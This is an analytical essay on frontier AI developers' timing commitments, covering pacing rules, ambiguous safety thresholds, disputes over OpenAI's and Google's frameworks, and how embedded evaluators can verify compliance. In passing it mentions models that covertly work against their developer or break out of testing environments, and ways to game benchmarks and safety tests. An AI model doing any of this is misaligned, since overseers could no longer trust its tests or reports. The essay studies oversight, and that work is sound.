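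The example also shows a possible loophole. From 15 March, a rival could buy access to the model and use it for its own AI research while the developer was still waiting. Lawmakers could close it by applying the wait to everyone, or developers could try to block such use, as Anthropic already does with its public models.

Anthropic is testing a shorter wait of 14 days after training for any model that advances the frontier. Its staff may still use the model for safety and security research if the company has confirmed that internal use is safe. If a company finished such a model every 120 days (an invented figure), a 14-day wait would keep its capability researchers on the older model for about 12 percent of the time. The proposed law would raise that to between 50 and 75 percent. Progress would slow by much less, because the researchers would still have the older model.

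Anthropic has reason to worry about the speed of this work. According to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, METR estimated in November that the company was improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, largely because of help from AI.

The pacing principle is the closest of the five to an if-then commitment with a regulator in charge. Its strength depends on where Congress or the agency sets the thresholds and how much safety each one requires. It has no rival condition because every American developer at the frontier would face the same requirement, so a company could wait without losing its place to a domestic competitor.

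Reports on the essay sometimes confuse training with release. The National's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei calls for AI guardrails and delays Claude update* (2026) opens by saying that Anthropic is postponing the release of its next model, but the six-week delay applies to the start of training. Anthropic does seem to have a separate hold on releases. According to Freedom Bunker, it will not make new frontier models generally available until it is better at detecting misuse. This safety condition is voluntary, and Anthropic alone decides when it has met it.

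### Too strong, or too weak

Critics on both sides objected to the November essay. Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of the AI video company Argil, argued that Amodei spends pages on aligning AI but none on aligning the officials who could shut it down. Requiring a court order would limit those officials' power, but as the October draft shows, the government might then be unable to act before a launch.

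Others suspected that Anthropic had missed its schedule and wanted the law to hold back its competitors. A speed limit does hurt the company that has just built the strongest model the most, and it gives the companies behind it time to catch up. Whether Anthropic would benefit therefore depends on whether it is ahead or behind when the law takes effect, which nobody can know in advance.

Amodei did answer one criticism, made by Townhall in September, that his first essay left out product liability. In the new essay, he writes that complying with safety rules should not protect a company from lawsuits, and that federal law should generally let states go further. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, strongly agrees with both points but considers even the best practice at Anthropic "woefully inadequate" for superintelligence. If he is right, a law that held every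 developer to Anthropic's standard would still allow models that nobody can control.

Noah Giansiracusa, a mathematician at Bentley University, told Scientific American after Anthropic's June essay that he thought Amodei wanted "to keep going full speed ahead". The six-week delay is some evidence against that view, though Anthropic also released two new flagship models in November.

The table compares the main proposals and laws.

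| Proposal or law | Trigger | Who decides | What it delays | Do rivals matter? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coordinated pausing, 2023 | A failed test for dangerous abilities | Developers, an auditor or a regulator | Development and release of similar models | Yes: one failure can stop several companies |
| EU Code of Practice, 2025 | Unacceptable systemic risk | The developer, under EU supervision | Development, release or use | Only as a safe reference model |
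| SB 53 and the RAISE Act | A new frontier model | The developer | Release, until it publishes its report | No |
| Anthropic's framework, June 2026 | Significant risk of catastrophe | The government | Deployment | No |
| Amodei's coordination step, September 2026 | Left to future agreement | Developers, with government support | Growth in capabilities | Yes |
| White House Accord, September 2026 | None | Each company | Nothing | No |
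| Anthropic's draft bill, October 2026 | Imminent catastrophic risk | A court | Deployment | No |
| Speed limit, November 2026 | A much stronger model | The law; an agency can extend it | Use of the model to improve the next | No |
| Pacing principle, November 2026 | Capability without matching safeguards | The authorities | Training or deployment | No |
| Florida's request, 2026 | No outside verification | A state court | Training at OpenAI | No |

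### Rivals outside the law's reach

American lawmakers can ignore rivalry between domestic developers because a law would bind them all, but it would not bind developers in China. Trump has used the risk of China catching up to argue for lighter rules, and Sacks thinks China is very unlikely to join a global agreement.

Amodei says American models rarely lead Chinese ones by more than 6 to 12 months. A wait of 60 to 90 days is between a sixth and a half of that lead. A single wait would shorten the lead by less than this, since research continues with the older model, but the loss could recur with each new generation. The lead may also be smaller than Amodei thinks. Freedom Bunker reports that Kimi K3.1 Pro, an open-weight Chinese model published in November, scored only 0.6 points below GPT-6 Astra on one index.

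Amodei proposes slowing China down as well. He wants the United States to block exports of chips and chipmaking equipment, cut off remote access to data centres, protect model weights and act against distillation. He asked Congress to pass three bills on chips and equipment. If these measures worked, they would lengthen the American lead and give American companies more time for safety. Chinese developers could still publish the models they had already trained.

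Amodei also describes several levels of international agreement, according to 24 Chasa's *Шефът на "Антропик": Развитието на най-мощните модели с изкуствен интелект*. Countries could ban clearly dangerous uses of AI, test models jointly before release, or limit how fast models improve themselves. He considers a broad slowdown or pause unlikely in the near future because governments could not easily verify it and one of them might cheat.

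Joint testing before release seems the most useful of these proposals against misuse, because an American rule that held back a dangerous model would achieve much less if a Chinese company had already published the weights of an equally dangerous one. That objection applies less to the speed limit, which mainly targets loss of control.

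## Can a timing commitment be written precisely enough to be broken?

Whether a company or a legislature writes a timing rule, it has to settle the same details. If it leaves one open, a developer can often release on the date it prefers and still claim to have kept the rule. A complete rule would answer ten questions:

1. Which models does it cover, and do updates to existing models count?
2. Which event does it delay: training, internal use, a limited release or a general one?
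3. Which tests count, and what result is a pass?
4. Which rivals matter?
5. When is a rival's model comparable?
6. How does the developer measure its lead?
7. Who decides, and who can overrule them?
8. How long does the delay last?
9. What exceptions are there?
10. How can the developer change the rule, and when does a change take effect?

Most of these questions are about the developer's own models and procedures, so the developer can answer them without outside help. The questions about rivals are harder because the answers depend on what other companies are doing in private.

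A company can escape an exact threshold if its commitment does not make clear which models are covered. In August 2025 xAI promised not to deploy any model that lied more than half the time on MASK, a test of honesty. A week later it released Grok Code Fast 1, which lied 71.9 percent of the time, as Gallagher reports in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*. xAI said the limit did not apply to a model designed for coding, but its commitment had not made that clear. Gallagher objects that the danger of losing control is arguably greater with coding agents, because they act on their own.

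### One clause, four release dates

Anthropic's promise to wait while it is ahead depends on several undefined terms. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) requires "clear evidence" that no competitor will "soon" have a highly capable model, and it lets the company stop waiting once it no longer believes it has a "significant lead".

Suppose Anthropic finishes such a model on 1 March, and the safety work would take until 1 July. It asks five well-informed people when the nearest rival will have a comparable model. They answer 15 April, 15 May, 1 June, 1 July and 15 August, and they don't change their estimates later.

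"Clear evidence" could mean the best overall estimate, and then the middle answer, 1 June, applies. It could also mean that no credible estimate points the other way, and then the earliest answer, 15 April, applies. The policy also gives no minimum for a "significant lead". The table shows when Anthropic could release the model under three possible minimums, if "soon" means within the same period.

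| Smallest significant lead | Middle estimate decides | Earliest estimate decides |
|---|---|---|
| One month | 1 May | 15 March |
| Two months | 1 April | 1 March (no delay) |
| Four months | 1 March (no delay) | 1 March (no delay) |

With a two-month minimum, a manager who relies on the middle estimate would conclude that Anthropic has to wait, while a colleague who wants all the estimates to agree would conclude that it can release the model immediately. Both readings of the clause are fair. Under every reading in the table, Anthropic could release the model at least two months before the safety work is finished.

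The Responsible Scaling Officer decides how to interpret the policy. To break this promise, Anthropic would have to stop waiting while it still believed it had a significant lead, and only its own managers know what they believe.

### A version that could be broken

A stricter version might look like this. The numbers are invented, and "the index" means a public benchmark that independent testers run on every major model.

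1. **Coverage.** This rule covers any new or updated model that scores at least three points higher on the index than every model we have already released.
2. **Safety minimum.** Whatever our rivals do, we will give nobody outside the company access, except testers, until an independent tester has had the final version for 20 working days. Its safeguards must also stop at least 990 of the tester's 1,000 attempts to get help with a biological weapon.
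3. **Extra wait.** If we are more than two months ahead, we will also wait until the safeguards stop 999 of 1,000 attempts.
4. **Lead.** We will compare our model's score with that of the best model released by Google, Meta, Moonshot AI, OpenAI or xAI. Our lead in months is the difference divided by the average monthly rise in the top public score over the past year.
5. **Time limit.** The extra wait ends when the model meets the higher standard, when our lead falls to two months or less, or after 120 days, whichever comes first. The safety minimum does not expire.
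6. **Exceptions.** Our board may vote to shorten the extra wait. We will publish the vote, the test results and the reasons at least ten working days before the release. Nobody may waive the safety minimum.
7. **Changes.** A change to this rule applies only to models whose training starts after we publish the change.

Suppose that on 1 March the new model has met the safety minimum, but its safeguards stop only 995 attempts. It scores 76 on the index, the best rival model scores 70, and the top score has been rising by two points a month. The lead is therefore three months, and the company must wait. If it released the model on 1 April without a published exception, it would break the rule.

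If a rival released a model on 20 April that scored 74, the lead would fall to one month and the company could release its own model that day. Otherwise the extra wait would end by 29 June.

### How to get round it

A developer could avoid the extra wait by running the index with the model's effort turned down. If the model scored 73 instead of 76, the developer's lead would shrink to a month and a half and the extra wait would not apply. The developer could also split a six-point improvement into three two-point updates, each too small for the rule to cover, unless the rule measured each update against the last model that had gone through the full procedure.

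A developer could also improve its chances of passing by repeating the safety test. If the test requires safeguards to stop at least 990 of 1,000 attempts, safeguards that stop 98.8 percent on average should fail, but they would pass by luck about 35 percent of the time. A developer that could take the test three times and report the best result would pass about 72 percent of the time. The rule would need to count every run of the test.

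The rule would go out of date even if the company were honest. Once the best models score close to 100 on the index, nobody can be more than a few points ahead, so the formula would show a small lead however large the real one was. The list of rivals would miss a new company. The biological test would not detect a model that could break out of its testing environment.

The formula also doesn't count models that rivals have built but not released. Anthropic finished training three such models between July and October 2026, according to *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* in The Indian Express. A competitor using the formula that autumn would have concluded that it was further ahead of Anthropic, or less far behind, than it really was.

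The safety minimum is the most durable part of the draft because it requires no information about anyone else. Its tests can still go out of date, but the company can replace them without guessing what its rivals are doing.

### Did OpenAI's framework cover GPT-5.3-Codex?

OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model, on 5 February 2026. It was the first model the company treated as High in cybersecurity. For such models, OpenAI's framework listed safeguards against misalignment to have in place before large-scale internal use.

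OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) announced that the company was activating its safeguards for the High level. But it also acknowledged that OpenAI monitored internal use only after the fact, which would not be adequate for a Safeguards Report on the risks of internal deployment.

OpenAI answered that the framework's wording was "ambiguous" and that it had meant to require these safeguards only when a model combined High hacking ability with long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for extended periods. The company judged that GPT-5.3-Codex lacked this autonomy. It had no robust test for long-range autonomy, so it relied on expert judgement and on substitutes such as TerminalBench, a benchmark of command-line tasks.

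The Midas Project, a watchdog group that tracks AI companies' safety policies, accused OpenAI of violating its own framework and therefore California's SB 53. *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) reports that OpenAI was confident it had complied. The group replied that OpenAI could not prove the model lacked autonomy, since a less advanced predecessor already led autonomy benchmarks, and that the company should have clarified the wording before the release. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, read the documents and did not find them ambiguous.

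The wording was already in doubt before February. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, the critique of the 2025 version, had listed misalignment safeguards as "probably" required at this level. The critique leaned towards the stricter interpretation, but OpenAI chose the looser one when it had a model ready to launch.

OpenAI also handled uncertainty in two different ways. It treated the model as High in cybersecurity because it could not rule that level out, but it treated the model as lacking long-range autonomy even though it could not reliably rule that out either. If OpenAI had applied the same caution to both, it would have needed the safeguards even under its own interpretation.

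California's attorney general would not confirm or deny an investigation. The same requirement came up again in July, after the Hugging Face break-in, when Fortune (2026) reported that some experts questioned whether OpenAI had properly implemented the safeguards.

### Did Google need to test Deep Think again?

On 12 February, a week after the Codex release, Google updated Deep Think, a mode of Gemini 3 for difficult reasoning problems. The new version scored 84.6 percent on ARC-AGI-2, a test of abstract reasoning, compared with 31.1 percent for Gemini 3 Pro. In its framework, Google promises new evaluations when an update brings "meaningful new capabilities or a material increase in performance".

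The Midas Project asked whether Google had published any. According to Gallagher, writing about the group's own investigation, a spokesperson first answered that Deep Think ran on the older Gemini 3 Pro, so the existing evaluations applied. When the group asked again, Google added that its additional safety evaluations had confirmed the model was safe to launch. A week after the update, Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro with its own safety document. Gallagher infers that Deep Think had been running on this new model all along, which is plausible but unconfirmed.

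Google's two answers do not strictly contradict each other. A company can believe that its old tests are sufficient and run more anyway, and it can promise to evaluate a model without promising to publish the results. But a score that more than doubled was very probably a "material increase in performance". Google could have argued that success at abstract puzzles does not make a model more dangerous, though its framework, as quoted, refers to performance in general. A numerical threshold, such as a ten-point gain on any of five named tests, would have settled whether the duty to evaluate applied.

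### Anthropic's moving threshold

Anthropic has tried harder than most companies to define its terms, but it has still had trouble. Its promises to delay depend on whether a model has crossed its threshold for automating AI research. It replaced the old threshold in February 2026, then revised the new definition in April and again in July. The table compares the April text, *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.1* (2026), with the July text.

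| Part of the definition | April | July |
|---|---|---|
| AI progress must be twice as fast as | the rate Anthropic would expect without significant help from AI | that rate, and also the fastest extended rate it has seen without such help |
| If the trend continues, it | "could lead" to even greater acceleration | "seems likely to lead" to it |

If AI tools only keep progress from slowing down, the threshold would probably be crossed under the April text and would not be crossed under the July text.

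Anthropic acknowledged that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize", and correcting a definition that gives the wrong answer is reasonable. But the July changes also made the threshold harder to cross when Anthropic's models were already close to it. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found it plausible that the models of 15 July, a week after the revision, had crossed the threshold. METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from those models was low.

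Putting a number in the definition did not settle whether the models had crossed the threshold. Anthropic had said in August that progress had sped up by less than a factor of two. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from the figures in Anthropic's private report. Even so, most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking that the models had not crossed the threshold by July.

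METR's later estimate, based on benchmark scores since October 2025, was 1.9, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Rodriguez, in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, gives METR's overall range as 1.3 to 3. A threshold of exactly two is inside both ranges, so no one could tell from the measurements which side of it Anthropic was on. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thezvi reports that Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, nonetheless read the November findings as showing that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold.

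Anthropic then announced, in a 10 November filing for its planned stock market listing, that it had met the threshold. It based this on its expectations for future models and its overall rate of progress, not on observations of current models. The day before, Anthropic had said in the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2 that the model did not meet the threshold, though it was uncertain about this. Both statements can be true because the definition counts both expected and observed acceleration.

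The filing could trigger Anthropic's promise to wait. The promise also covers models that Anthropic is about to build, so if a model in the filing is imminent, whether Anthropic must wait depends on what counts as clear evidence about rivals. But the filing doesn't identify the models or give a date. Zinner notes that Anthropic was still "evaluating the implications", and the company does not appear to have announced whether it considers itself in the lead.

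### The case for flexible wording

The best argument against exact rules is Anthropic's experience with them. Until October 2024, its policy relied on tests chosen in advance. It then began requiring an affirmative argument that a model was far enough from a dangerous threshold. The company explained that fixed tests might miss new risks or be stricter than the danger justified, and that its most accurate tests changed too often for the board to approve each one beforehand.

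Other exact requirements also worked badly. A three-month testing schedule led teams to run frequent evaluations instead of improving them. Anthropic dropped a sixfold safety buffer because the science of evaluation could not support such a precise figure. It also concluded that an early threshold for a model's ability to copy itself and survive on its own was too low to justify stronger safeguards. A company that applied that threshold rigidly could have held back models for little benefit.

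Holden Karnofsky, whose paper made if-then commitments well known, now thinks specific commitments were a mistake and prefers aspirational goals, according to Mowshowitz. Dean Ball, a writer on AI policy, makes a similar argument about legislation. He thinks SB 53 is better for not prescribing standards, because the technology changes too quickly for lawmakers to choose good ones.

Legal enforcement gives companies another reason to be vague, because every exact promise in a published framework adds to the risk of a fine under SB 53. Shortly before the law took effect, Anthropic published a separate Frontier Compliance Framework to satisfy it. Gallagher describes that document as much thinner than the voluntary policy, because it defines levels of risk but attaches no binding safeguards to them. Anthropic was therefore legally bound only by the vaguer of the two documents.

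### A rule nobody can break

The argument for precise wording is that a commitment too vague to be broken doesn't constrain the company. Mowshowitz found that version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy relied on flexibility and on the company making a "strong argument", so readers had to trust the company. Vague wording also makes it harder for employees to argue for delaying a release, because they can't point to a specific rule the company is about to break. OpenAI's staff had such a rule when they could not rule out that GPT-6 Astra had reached the Critical level.

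A developer can avoid breaking even a precisely worded commitment by withdrawing it in time. Anthropic had promised to define the tests for each new safety level before it built models at the level below. It dropped that promise in March 2025, so the promise no longer applied when, less than two months later, it released Claude Opus 4, the first model to which it applied its ASL-3 safeguards. The last clause of the invented draft prevents this by applying changes only to models whose training has not yet begun.

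Anthropic can write precise goals. Its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* records a goal from February 2026 to develop, by 1 January 2027, an internal method of finding jailbreaks at least as good as the combined efforts of everyone in its bug bounty programme, which pays outsiders to find them. The company would judge success by comparing the two sets of findings in a report. It declared the goal complete on 6 October. However, no release depended on the goal, and Anthropic describes its roadmap goals as public goals, not hard commitments.

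The delay that Anthropic announced in November lasts six weeks, but CyberScoop's *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (2026) quotes Amodei as saying the company could extend it "if we are not satisfied with our safety and security progress by January". He did not define "satisfied", but the vagueness does limited harm because it can only lengthen the delay. The "in the lead" clause, however, lets Anthropic end the delay based on its own judgement about its rivals.

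A good timing rule could use the same combination, with exact terms to set the earliest release date and judgement to move it later. If a fixed test missed a new danger, managers could hold the model back. If the test became too strict, the company could make an exception, but only after publishing its reasons. This would preserve much of the flexibility that Anthropic wanted in 2024 while leaving a minimum that outsiders could recognise. The approach works less well for a condition that allows an earlier release in response to a rival's, because the developer would still have to judge what its competitors have built.

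## Can outsiders check that a timing commitment was kept?

Outsiders can easily check when a company released a model, but they can rarely check whether a rule should have delayed the release. They would need to know what the tests showed, when the company learned this, why the release date did or didn't move, and what rivals had at the time.

| Fact | Public evidence | Who holds the rest | How the evidence can mislead |
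|---|---|---|---|
| What the tests showed | System cards, risk reports, outside testers' reports | The developer's evaluators, and outside testers for their own tests | The developer can leave out bad runs or test a different version |
| When the company knew | Publication dates, occasional announcements | Staff with access to test logs, messages and minutes | The company can count from its formal decision, not from the first worrying score |
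| Why the date moved | Executives' statements | Senior managers | Several reasons may be true, and the company chooses which to give |
| What rivals had | Released models and their scores | Each rival | Rivals can hide a strong model or oversell a weak one |

A published result can look more reassuring than the private one. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic put the speed-up from AI below a factor of two in its public August report, but added in the private version that the true figure might plausibly exceed two. Anthropic may have meant both passages honestly, but readers of the public version had less reason to suspect that the company had crossed its threshold.

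Dates can be just as hard to establish. OpenAI announced that it could not rule out the Critical level for GPT-6 Astra, then concluded 25 days later that the model had reached it. Either date could count as the day the company "knew". Google left a journalist's question about government testing unanswered, and later told *Time* that it had shared Gemini 2.5 Pro with the UK's AI Security Institute only after releasing the model.

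### Why a missed delay leaves no trace

Suppose a company privately plans to launch a model on 15 March but launches it on 1 July. It may have needed the time to repair the model's safeguards, lacked the computing power to serve customers, or saved the launch for its developer conference. Outsiders can't tell which from the launch itself, and if the company never announced the March date, they don't know there was a delay.

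Altman's explanations are the only evidence that safety caused the second delay to OpenAI's open-weight model but not the first. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, thezvi reports that Amodei has cited the delay of Claude Mythos as a case of Anthropic accepting a cost, while conceding that critics could suggest an ulterior motive. Thezvi doesn't believe there was a scheme, but thinks that in several of Amodei's examples other legitimate considerations forced the company's decision, including some the public couldn't see.

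Internal records could often distinguish between these explanations. A safety delay should leave records of a failed test, engineers assigned to fix the problem, and a new test shortly before launch. In a computing shortage, the launch date would depend on when servers arrived, whatever the test results.

A company can release a model it should have delayed without leaving any public evidence. Suppose ten models fail a test that should delay their release. The company announces delays for five and releases the other five on schedule without mentioning the results. Outsiders see five delays and no violations, so the company appears to have followed its rule every time, even though it did so only half the time.

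Outsiders may later learn whether a company kept its commitment through a leak, an accident or the company's own candour. The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex began with an admission in OpenAI's system card, without which the Midas Project would have had much less evidence. If companies get into trouble mainly over what they disclose, they have a reason to disclose less.

### Documents, staff and the law

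In system cards and risk reports, developers describe their own tests. Anthropic promises an outside review of a Risk Report only if two conditions are met. First, the report must cover a model over Anthropic's threshold for automating AI research, so a biological weapons risk alone would not be enough. Second, the public version must be so heavily redacted that readers could not meaningfully judge the conclusions. The Long-Term Benefit Trust can also request a review, and it must approve the choice of reviewers.

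Even a required review would probably come too late to delay a release. The reviewers receive the report within a week of the Board receiving it, and Anthropic asks them to comment publicly within 30 days. By then, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer have approved the report and any deployment plans that depend on it. Anthropic says it will try to move the review earlier.

METR has reviewed several reports when neither condition applied. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* drew on a version of a report that included five passages withheld from the public, a draft of an internal review, and answers to more than two dozen questions. For a 2025 pilot, METR used internal documents, written answers and interviews with key employees. Such material is enough to test an argument, but Anthropic supplied it. METR acknowledged at the time that its methods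 would not be reliable if a developer tried to manipulate the review.

About once a year, Anthropic also commissions a third party to check whether it followed the policy's main procedural commitments. The review doesn't cover "substantive outcomes", so the reviewer could check whether the Board had approved a report that relied heavily on marginal risk, but not whether the Board was right to approve it. The policy doesn't commit Anthropic to publishing the findings.

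Employees are better placed than any annual reviewer to notice a problem. At least 200 of them see Anthropic's unredacted Risk Reports, so many people would know if the public version was misleading. Employees can report a suspected breach anonymously to the Responsible Scaling Officer or to an executive who does not report to that officer. The Board receives quarterly updates and hears promptly about any confirmed breach that poses a material safety risk. Anthropic may then inform the public but doesn't have to.

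According to thezvi in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, OpenAI recently fired three safety researchers who had been closely involved in METR's investigation of the Hugging Face break-in, ostensibly for sharing information improperly during an outside collaboration. Even if OpenAI was justified, their former colleagues may now hesitate to talk to outside assessors.

California's SB 53 prohibits large developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or compliance with their own frameworks, except for reasonable statements made in good faith. Gallagher gives the maximum penalty as $1 million per violation, which equals one month's payments from 5,000 subscribers to OpenAI's $200 plan. A false statement in a stock market filing could cost far more, because investors can sue over their losses. Either way, someone must first discover that the statement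 was false, and Gallagher points out that current law provides no independent check.

A promise is much easier to check when it concerns a public document. In 2023, Anthropic promised to define the tests for each new safety level in advance. Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* compared that promise with the policy in force when Anthropic released Claude Opus 4, and found the tests missing. Anthropic did not mention the change in its main version history, but did discuss it in a marked-up comparison linked from the same page. A journalist could check the promise within hours of the launch because the promise, the policy and the release were all public.

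### Scoring companies on their promises

Wang, Huang, Klyman and colleagues (2025) graded 16 companies' public disclosures in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* They used a detailed rubric based on the eight commitments that companies made in 2023. OpenAI scored highest, with 83 percent, and the average was just over half. Eleven companies scored zero on protecting their model weights.

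A company that protected its weights well but published nothing about it would also get zero, so the scores partly measure openness. The commitments included testing before release but did not specify how a failed test should affect the release date, so a high score is weak evidence that a company would delay.

The Midas Project collects cases in which companies evaded, ignored or rewrote their policies. Its list shows that this happens, but not how often, because it leaves out the promises that companies kept. Gallagher, who writes for the group, cautions that an audit of Anthropic's legally binding framework would probably find full compliance, because the framework is so easy to follow. Gallagher would rather have an independent body write the standards under a regulator's supervision, as with American accounting rules.

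### Evaluators inside the company

An embedded evaluator could in principle establish the first three facts. Amodei called such evaluators the key step in making any pacing commitment verifiable. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) adds that they can follow a company's decisions about how to build and deploy its models, and speak directly to employees. In the earlier example, an evaluator with that access could read the result of the failed 1 March test, find out who had received it, and ask why the launch was still set for 15 March.

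Six METR employees started work at Anthropic in October 2026. CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that their access to internal systems roughly matches that of Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. They cannot see customer data or legally privileged information, and they generally cannot see model architecture. Anthropic cannot veto their findings about risks, incidents or its practices. It can require narrowly defined redactions, which METR may criticise publicly without revealing what was redacted.

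Anthropic's other evaluators have fewer rights. Those on the lowest of its three tiers carry out narrow investigations and need Anthropic's approval to publish. That tier includes SecureBio, which is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in the August Risk Report. Anthropic therefore controls what SecureBio can publish about the danger most likely to hold back a release under an if-then commitment. Anthropic says it will consider giving SecureBio more freedom after this review.

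OpenAI announced its own arrangements on 16 November, with narrower tasks. The table compares them with METR's position at Anthropic.

| Evaluator | Task | Access | Publication | Can it examine release decisions? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Risks, incidents and company practices | Close to that of internal risk teams | No veto; narrow redactions | Probably |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI, four months | Whether models covertly work against their developer, and whether OpenAI would notice | Agreed models, training records and approved staff | Two reports; OpenAI can redact confidential evidence | Not part of the task |
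| METR at OpenAI | Misaligned behaviour in the largest reinforcement learning run | Samples and monitoring records from that run | Independent, but OpenAI can redact confidential information | Not part of the task |
| Transluce at OpenAI, six weeks | Quality of OpenAI's alignment tests | A handful of models, past results and safety cases | Nothing on internal-only models; redactions elsewhere | Perhaps in 2027 |
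| Goodfire at OpenAI | Analysing models' internal workings during training | "Deep access" to models and systems | Some findings; mainly for OpenAI's researchers | Not part of the task |

As thezvi points out, none of OpenAI's four assessors is checking whether the company follows its own safety commitments. That could change in early 2027, when OpenAI and Transluce intend to run a second assessment lasting about eight weeks. It would include information on how evaluation results inform release decisions.

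Transluce cannot publish results about internal-only models, according to its *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*. A model remains internal-only while its release is delayed, so Transluce could not publicly report a dangerous result before the model was released. It will give its full findings to the OpenAI board's Safety and Security Committee, which can act on them.

Apollo cannot publish what an employee tells it unless OpenAI formally confirms the statement or Apollo can establish it independently. Apollo may, however, reveal that OpenAI refused to confirm something. The restriction matters most when Apollo is asking why a date moved, since managers may have discussed the real reason without writing it down.

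OpenAI can also ask assessors to delay publication, according to its *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that, under one of the principles OpenAI published in September, developers should have time to fix problems before assessors publish them. This is sensible for a security flaw that attackers could exploit, but a finding that a model should not be released is much less useful if it appears after the launch.

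Altman promised "employee-like" access in September, but Transluce says its access is not comparable. If an employee whom OpenAI has not approved contacts Apollo, Apollo must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, objected that no assessor can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. OpenAI replied that embedded assessments have no agreed standards yet, that it expects to deepen its relationships with assessors, and that they can ask to speak to more staff. Apollo's terms bar OpenAI from withholding data merely because it is unfavourable, according to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*.

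Outsiders with good access also need enough time to use it. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that the researchers who investigated the Hugging Face break-in had only six days on site in total. There was so much material that the researchers delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, whose output often missed key details or was wrong.

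Anthropic compares its evaluators to the examiners that regulators place inside large banks. Gyges (2026) replies in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR is too small and too close to the industry. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to AI company employees, and that it shares a research centre with some of them. Gyges also objects that Anthropic can withdraw whatever authority it has given METR. A bank can't dismiss its examiners, whereas Anthropic could expel METR, though it would at least have to explain itself publicly. But an evaluator that feared expulsion might soften its criticism long before then without anyone outside knowing.

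A separate METR investigation, which Anthropic invited before it had embedded evaluators, gives some idea of how redactions work in practice. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, but METR could still publish its main conclusions and disclose the redactions in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but said publishing the details could give competitors a roadmap for going faster.

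A finding about a release date should need fewer redactions. An evaluator could report that a model failed a safety evaluation on 1 March and that managers knew on 2 March without revealing how the company trained it. Evidence about the company's lead is more sensitive, because competitors would want to know how far behind they are.

### Judging rivals' unreleased models

An evaluator inside Anthropic could establish what its managers believed about competitors by reading their memos. That would be nearly enough to check Anthropic's promise to wait while it is ahead, because the promise depends on the company's own beliefs. Similar access to OpenAI's memos would not be enough to check its adjustment clause, which depends on the facts about a rival's model.

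Rivals may not want outsiders to know how capable or well safeguarded their models are. If OpenAI secretly had a model nearly as good as Anthropic's, it could keep Anthropic waiting by saying nothing. A company that wants to impress investors, customers or recruits may instead advertise a model that is months from completion, and so end a competitor's wait too early. Few companies would voluntarily disclose that their safeguards are weak.

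Outsiders also learn about unreleased models late. The Indian Express reported that Anthropic's Model 3 had finished training more than five weeks before METR's November report gave its completion date. That delay is longer than the four-week limit on a rival's response in the two-firm example.

METR now works with both Anthropic and OpenAI, but Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* reports that even METR researchers working with Anthropic on other projects cannot see the embedded team's work. The Indian Express' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* adds that negotiators had discussed barring evaluators embedded at one company from working at another at the same time. Such restrictions protect trade secrets, but they also prevent anyone from measuring one company's lead over another.

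### A confidential comparison

A trusted third party could measure how far ahead a developer is without revealing any scores. Once a month, it would run the same test on each developer's best model, released or not, and tell each company only whether it was more than two months ahead. Suppose three companies' models score 76, 71 and 70, and the top score has been rising by two points a month. The first company leads by five points, or two and a half months, so it would be told "yes" and the others "no".

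The third party would have to run the test itself, so that no developer could understate its lead. It would also have to limit each company to one entry a month. Otherwise, a company that knew its nearest rival had one of 16 possible scores could submit deliberately weakened models and work out the rival's score from four yes-or-no answers.

The scheme would cover only the companies that joined, and a company that refused to join might be ahead of them all. It would also need approval under competition law. Even an honest "no" could tempt a company with a small lead to cut corners, as in Armstrong and colleagues' model.

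### Records lodged before release

A developer can create better evidence about its own tests without help from rivals. When a test ends, the developer could give the results to an outside auditor or publish a cryptographic hash, a short string of characters computed from the results file. The hash reveals practically nothing about the file's contents. If the developer later discloses the file, anyone can recompute the hash and compare it with the published one to check whether the file has been altered.

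Publishing a file's hash proves that the file existed at that time, but not that it is accurate or complete. A company could run ten tests, publish ten hashes and disclose only the most favourable file. To rule this out, the company would have to submit a numbered list of planned tests in advance and eventually disclose every result, so that outsiders could see if any were missing.

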